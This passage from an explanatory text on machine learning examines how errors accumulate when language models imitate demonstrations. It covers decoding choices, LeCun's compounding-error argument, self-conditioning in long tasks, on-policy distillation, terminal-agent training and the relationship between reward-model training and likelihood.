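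If errors did not accumulate, the total error over a text would be its length times the average error on the original passages. The measured total grew faster, at a rate Arora and colleagues describe as near-quadratic. The table shows how far the total exceeded this baseline for several ways of choosing tokens. *Greedy* output always takes the most likely token, and *beam search* keeps the five most likely partial texts at each step. A *temperature* above 1 makes unlikely tokens more probable.

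| Way of choosing tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 90% | 7,833 |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% | 10,966 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% | 23,729 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% | 25,225 |
| Human text | – | 3% | 28,739 |

An excess of 61 per cent means that the total error is 1.61 times what it would be without accumulation. One of the paper's graphs shows an excess above 70 per cent for greedy output. The quadratic bound would allow a factor of several hundred for texts of this length, so the curve has roughly the shape that the theory predicts but is far below the worst case. The expert's evaluation of the greedy text is also doubtful, because the expert was trained on Wikipedia, which contains few passages that repeat one sentence over and over.

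Their results do show why a good average loss can be misleading. The log loss on held-out passages correlated at 0.9997 with the average error on those passages, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the learner's own text.

### Sampled text and the likeliest text

Sampling at temperature 1 uses the policy exactly as it was trained, so the 39 per cent figure is the best estimate of the effect of cloning itself. Greedy decoding changes the policy, which causes the extra error and most of the repetition. These problems have more to do with action ambiguity than with drift.

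Most prefixes have many good continuations. A language model can give each of them some probability, so it needn't average them as a driving model trained with squared loss does. But always choosing the most likely token can produce unnatural text, even if the model's probabilities match the writers' exactly. Suppose a passage has 20 places where writers independently use one phrase 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Greedy output uses the first phrase all 20 times. Writers would do that in only about one passage in 27,000, and on average they would use the second phrase eight times.

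Arora and colleagues suggest that a moderate amount of randomness also keeps the prefix from drifting into a loop. This is plausible, but more randomness isn't always better. They judge the text at temperature 1.2 the most coherent, but the sample they print describes General Grant's arrest at a fictitious "Battle of Camp Amish".

When a question has one right answer, the final answer should not vary, and picking the most likely token is often better than sampling. Whether to sample when several continuations are plausible therefore depends on whether they are all good or some are mistakes.

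### LeCun's argument about long answers

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has used compounding error to argue that language models can't be reliable over long answers. If each token has a chance e of making the answer wrong, and nothing that follows can put it right, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n .$$

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 500-token answer is correct 0.7 per cent of the time.

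Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The success rate falls to one half after log 0.5/log(1 − e) steps, which is 69 steps for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001. Improving accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long, even though the gain looks small on a test of single steps.

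The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token. Suppose instead that a model gets 20 per cent of tokens wrong in 5 per cent of its answers and none wrong in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1 per cent, but 95 per cent of its answers have no errors, however long they are. This is another form of the snow example from the proofs.

The other assumption is that no error can be repaired. A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. Suppose each token has a 1 per cent chance of making a sound argument unsound, and each later token has a 10 per cent chance of correcting an unsound one. The chance that the argument is sound then falls towards 0.1/0.11, or about 91 per cent, but no lower, however long the answer is. A mistake in a poem or a summary may not need repairing.

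So (1 − e)^n is correct for tasks where a single error means failure, but it doesn't hold for language models in general. Experiments are needed to find out how often real errors cluster and how often models correct them.

### Closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested cloning on a bracket task in which the model cannot repair a mistake. The model gets a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and must add exactly H more symbols so that every bracket closes in the right order. The reward is 1 if the completed string is valid and 0 otherwise. The expert and the learner were both small six-layer GPT-2-style networks.

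This was the task where the learner's shortfall clearly rose with the horizon. The proposed explanation is that longer strings need a more complex policy, but the evidence is the size of the expert's weights, which is only a rough proxy for complexity. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a harder policy from other effects of length. It also gives less support to horizon-independent cloning for text than the walking-robot experiment gave for control.

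### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to have easy steps and require no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in it. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any working. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5 per cent per turn would produce that result.

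However, the error rate rose as the conversation went on. To test whether this was due to the conversation's length or the model's earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes.

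Accurate imitation could produce the same behaviour. In a collection of worked sums, for example, nine out of ten writers might be careful and get 1 per cent of answers wrong, while the tenth is careless and gets 30 per cent wrong. A reader who has seen none of a writer's answers should put the chance of an error at 3.9 per cent. After one wrong answer, the writer is probably the careless one, and the chance of another error is 23 per cent. If the first ten answers are all right instead, the chance is 1.1 per cent. A model with a low log loss has to make this inference. When the model runs, it applies the same inference to its own errors, although they are not evidence of a careless writer. The copycat driver made a similar mistake by treating its own past actions as information about the road.

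Self-conditioning reduces the chance of doing well after the first mistake. It does not affect the chance of a flawless run, because every answer in such a run follows a correct history. It therefore matters most for tasks where a model can still succeed after a mistake, which are the tasks where LeCun's formula is too pessimistic.

*Thinking models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer, didn't show the effect. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy stayed the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get answers right instead of continuing the text in the most likely way. Or the software may help by removing the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each answer afresh. Removing earlier turns also helped models without thinking,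 but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Another test had models add many numbers in a single turn. With an accuracy of at least 80 per cent, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-error formula, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. The models date from 2025. Addition is an easy test because a model can add the numbers in any order. Still, the result shows that the e in LeCun's formula can become very small.

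### Letting the student write

*Distillation* trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher generates texts and the student is trained on them by behavioral cloning. Another version also gives the student the teacher's probability for every possible next token, but the prefixes still come from a fixed set of texts.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, let the student write instead. For a prompt x, the student produces a text y of |y| tokens. The teacher then gives its own next-token probabilities at every prefix of that text, and the student trains to match them. With p_T for the teacher and p_S for the student, the loss is

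$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\,\|\,p_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right].$$

This is essentially DAgger for text. The teacher is a much more convenient expert than a person labeling actions in a moving car, because it can label every token of every text and gives a probability for each possible next token instead of a single action.

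The loss is still a sum over single tokens. Each update treats the student's text as fixed, so the student learns what to write after a bad prefix but isn't penalised for having produced that prefix. MiniLLM, a method from the same year, includes the effect of each token on later ones, so its objective is trajectory-level. Agarwal and colleagues consider their own method simpler and more stable, because MiniLLM needs several extra tricks to stabilise training.

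The tests used T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. All the students had first been trained on the task with ordinary examples, because the teacher's feedback is of little use when the student's text is gibberish. Averaged over the student sizes, training on the students' own text produced 2.1 times the improvement of the usual methods on summarisation, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on school arithmetic. On summarisation, it did better with 5 per cent of the articles and no human summaries than training on fixed texts did with all the articles and their summaries.

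That comparison uses equal or less data, but it does not equalize compute. A rough calculation suggests how much the difference matters. A network needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it. For a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student, the operations per token, in billions, are as follows.

| | Student writes | Teacher writes or scores | Student trains | Total for ten passes |
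|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the teacher's text | – | 6, once | 1.5 per pass | 21 |
| Teacher's probabilities on fixed text | – | 6 per pass | 1.5 per pass | 75 |
| Teacher's probabilities on the student's text | 0.5 per pass | 6 per pass | 1.5 per pass | 80 |

Having the student write its own text adds only about 7 per cent to the arithmetic needed to use the teacher's probabilities, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the advantage over the middle row. It adds more in time, because a model writes one token after another but can score a finished text all at once. With the same amount of computation, plain cloning could make nearly five times as many passes or use more text from the teacher, and Agarwal and colleagues don't test whether that would close the gap.

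### Teachers who know what the student can't see

On-policy distillation has since become a standard part of training. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it. In a popular variant, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with a correct solution added to its prompt. The student doesn't have that solution when it answers alone.

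Such a teacher resembles the demonstrators who relied on counts and plans that robot policies couldn't observe. If a problem has ten equally plausible answers, a teacher that has been given the solution can state the right one immediately. A student trained to imitate this will also answer immediately but be right only one time in ten, although it might have found the answer by working through the problem. Letting the student write the prefixes doesn't help, because the teacher still has the answer at every prefix. The teacher's advice is useful only where having the solution changes its reasoning in ways the student could have found for itself.

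Armandpour and colleagues measured how often the advice points the right way, without training anything. At a given prefix, they let the student continue many times after each likely next token and counted how many continuations reached the correct answer. Write p_j for the student's probability of token j, S_j for the success rate after that token, and S̄ for the student's average success rate at this prefix. The change in the student's raw score for token j that raises its success fastest is proportional to

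$$p_j\,(S_j-\bar S).$$

If the student is equally likely to choose either of two tokens, and they lead to success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the formula gives +0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. If the teacher's preference is only about wording, such as "therefore" over "so", both tokens have the same success rate and the ideal change is zero. The researchers compared this ideal change with the one distillation would make by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if their directions are unrelated.

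| Student and test | Answers that ended up correct | Answers that ended up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, reading comprehension | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, reading comprehension | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, exam questions | 0.009 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, exam questions | 0.012 | 0.028 |

The teacher's advice was better on answers that went wrong, though the difference in the last row could be chance. This is somewhat reassuring about the method, because the teacher is also a language model, and if it conditioned on errors as the models in the adding task did, it might have recommended more of them. But all the values are close to zero. Most of the advice at any one token has little to do with success, and training presumably works because a weak signal adds up over many tokens.

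No kind of teacher was best in every case. Showing the teacher a summary of the solution instead of the full solution nearly doubled the agreement for the larger student but slightly lowered it for the smaller one. Showing the teacher a wrong solution alongside the right one hurt on easy questions but helped on competition mathematics. Armandpour and colleagues suspect that the student has to be able to follow whatever the teacher has seen.

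### Agents trained on a teacher's trajectories

An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools, for example by typing commands into a computer terminal. Its prefix contains the computer's replies as well as its own text, so the next state is no longer certain. A bad command can also delete a file. Agents therefore face some of the same difficulties as robots.

Developers commonly train small agents to imitate the recorded sessions of larger ones. Dang, Just and Jia (2026) studied how much of each session to use in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained Qwen3-8B on sessions in which DeepSeek-V3.2 completed terminal tasks, cutting every session off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They then ran each agent eight times on every task of Terminal-Bench, a set of practical terminal tasks.

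| Tokens kept | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Successes after recovering from a failure | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Longer demonstrations helped only up to 12,000 tokens. Dang and colleagues report that the agent trained on 16,000 tokens took more steps per success (12.7 against 10.8), which they call over-persistence. The repeated evaluations suggest that the drop from 29 to 26 tasks isn't testing noise. They don't show how much retraining the agent would change the result, and robot policies trained by behavioral cloning could differ greatly from one checkpoint to the next.

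They connect longer demonstrations with better recovery from errors, but their counts support this only weakly. The idea is natural because the later parts of a session show the teacher dealing with failed commands, and Pomerleau's careful drivers couldn't supply such recordings. Successes that involved a recovery rose by a third between 4,000 and 12,000 tokens, but successes without any failure rose faster, from 17 to 29, so longer demonstrations seem to have made the agent better in general.

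Dang and colleagues argue that the last 4,000 tokens don't help because histories late in a session vary so much that the student has too few examples of each kind. To address this, they train on short beginnings first, then add only the continuations to which the resulting model already assigns fairly high probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126. Using half of the long continuations still gave 122 successes and cut training time by 23 per cent. The method also improved results on two other sets of tasks.

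Another explanation comes from the theory of misspecified policies. An 8-billion-parameter student can't reproduce everything its teacher does, so log loss can give too much weight to a few sessions that the student can't match. Leaving out unlikely continuations removes those sessions. It may also remove the rare situations the student could learn most from, so the best selection could differ for a larger student.

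### Rewards for whole responses

Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a trajectory-level objective for text, because it scores whole responses that the model has written. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to write responses with a high predicted reward.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask what this roundabout procedure gains over fitting the policy to the preferences directly. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 70 per cent of the time. The standard reward model represents this as a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A policy that maximises reward plus entropy then chooses A with probability e^0.85/(e^0.85 + 1), which is 70 per cent. Fitting the policy's own probabilities to the comparisons also gives 70 per cent.

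A general proof shows that, under strict conditions, reinforcement learning on a learned reward gives the same policy as maximum-likelihood training directly on the comparisons. Any policy defines a reward, which is the log-probability it gives to a whole response. If the reward model can express exactly these rewards and no others, the reward that best fits the comparisons is the log-probability under some policy, and that same policy maximises the reward plus the entropy term. The model's own samples add no information about what people prefer, because all the reward model's information about preferences comes from the same comparisons.

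A similar result has been proved for demonstrations. A variant of SPIN raises the probability of human text and lowers that of the model's own samples. Lowering the probability of the samples has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all possible texts sum to 1 whatever the weights are. The average update is therefore the same as in plain behavioral cloning.

In practice the longer route still works better. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser for both routes. For the longer route, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new comparison. The longer route beat direct fitting when GPT-4o judged the summaries, and it also improved a model already trained directly on the original comparisons.

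The standard reason for letting a learner act is that it learns to recover from its own mistakes. They doubt that this applies here, because a language model can't take back what it has written. That seems too strict for models that can write a correction, but it is fair for a short summary. They also tested several other explanations for the advantage. For instance, nearly tripling the number of posts with the reward model's judgements barely helped, so having more training samples doesn't seem to explain it.

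Their explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing. In a maze, a reward function only has to identify the exit and the walls, while a policy needs the right direction at every junction. If training finds simple rewards more easily, the longer route, through a reward, searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward. Inverse reinforcement learning relies on the same idea when it infers that a driver likes fast roads. Consistent with their explanation, reward models that scored a whole summary at once predicted held-out preferences better than those that had to add up a score for each token. The paper presents the explanation as a hypothesis that survived its tests.

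The equivalence doesn't cover rewards from outside the recordings, such as those based on whether a program runs or a sum is right. These rewards provide information that the recordings lack, so the learner can become better than its teacher. In one experiment, Agarwal and colleagues combined distillation with a reward for summaries that agreed with the article, and the student's summaries became more factually consistent than the teacher's.

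For a reward of this kind, Armandpour and colleagues show that Dr. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning, changes the token scores on average in proportion to p_j(S_j − S̄). Each token gets credit for what tends to follow it, which cloning does not measure. But each response yields only one number, so the estimate for any one token is very noisy, whereas a teacher provides feedback on every token. Both methods also share the factor p_j, so the score of a token that the student almost never writes hardly changes, however good the token is. Demonstrations remain the more direct way to teach a model something it would not have tried.
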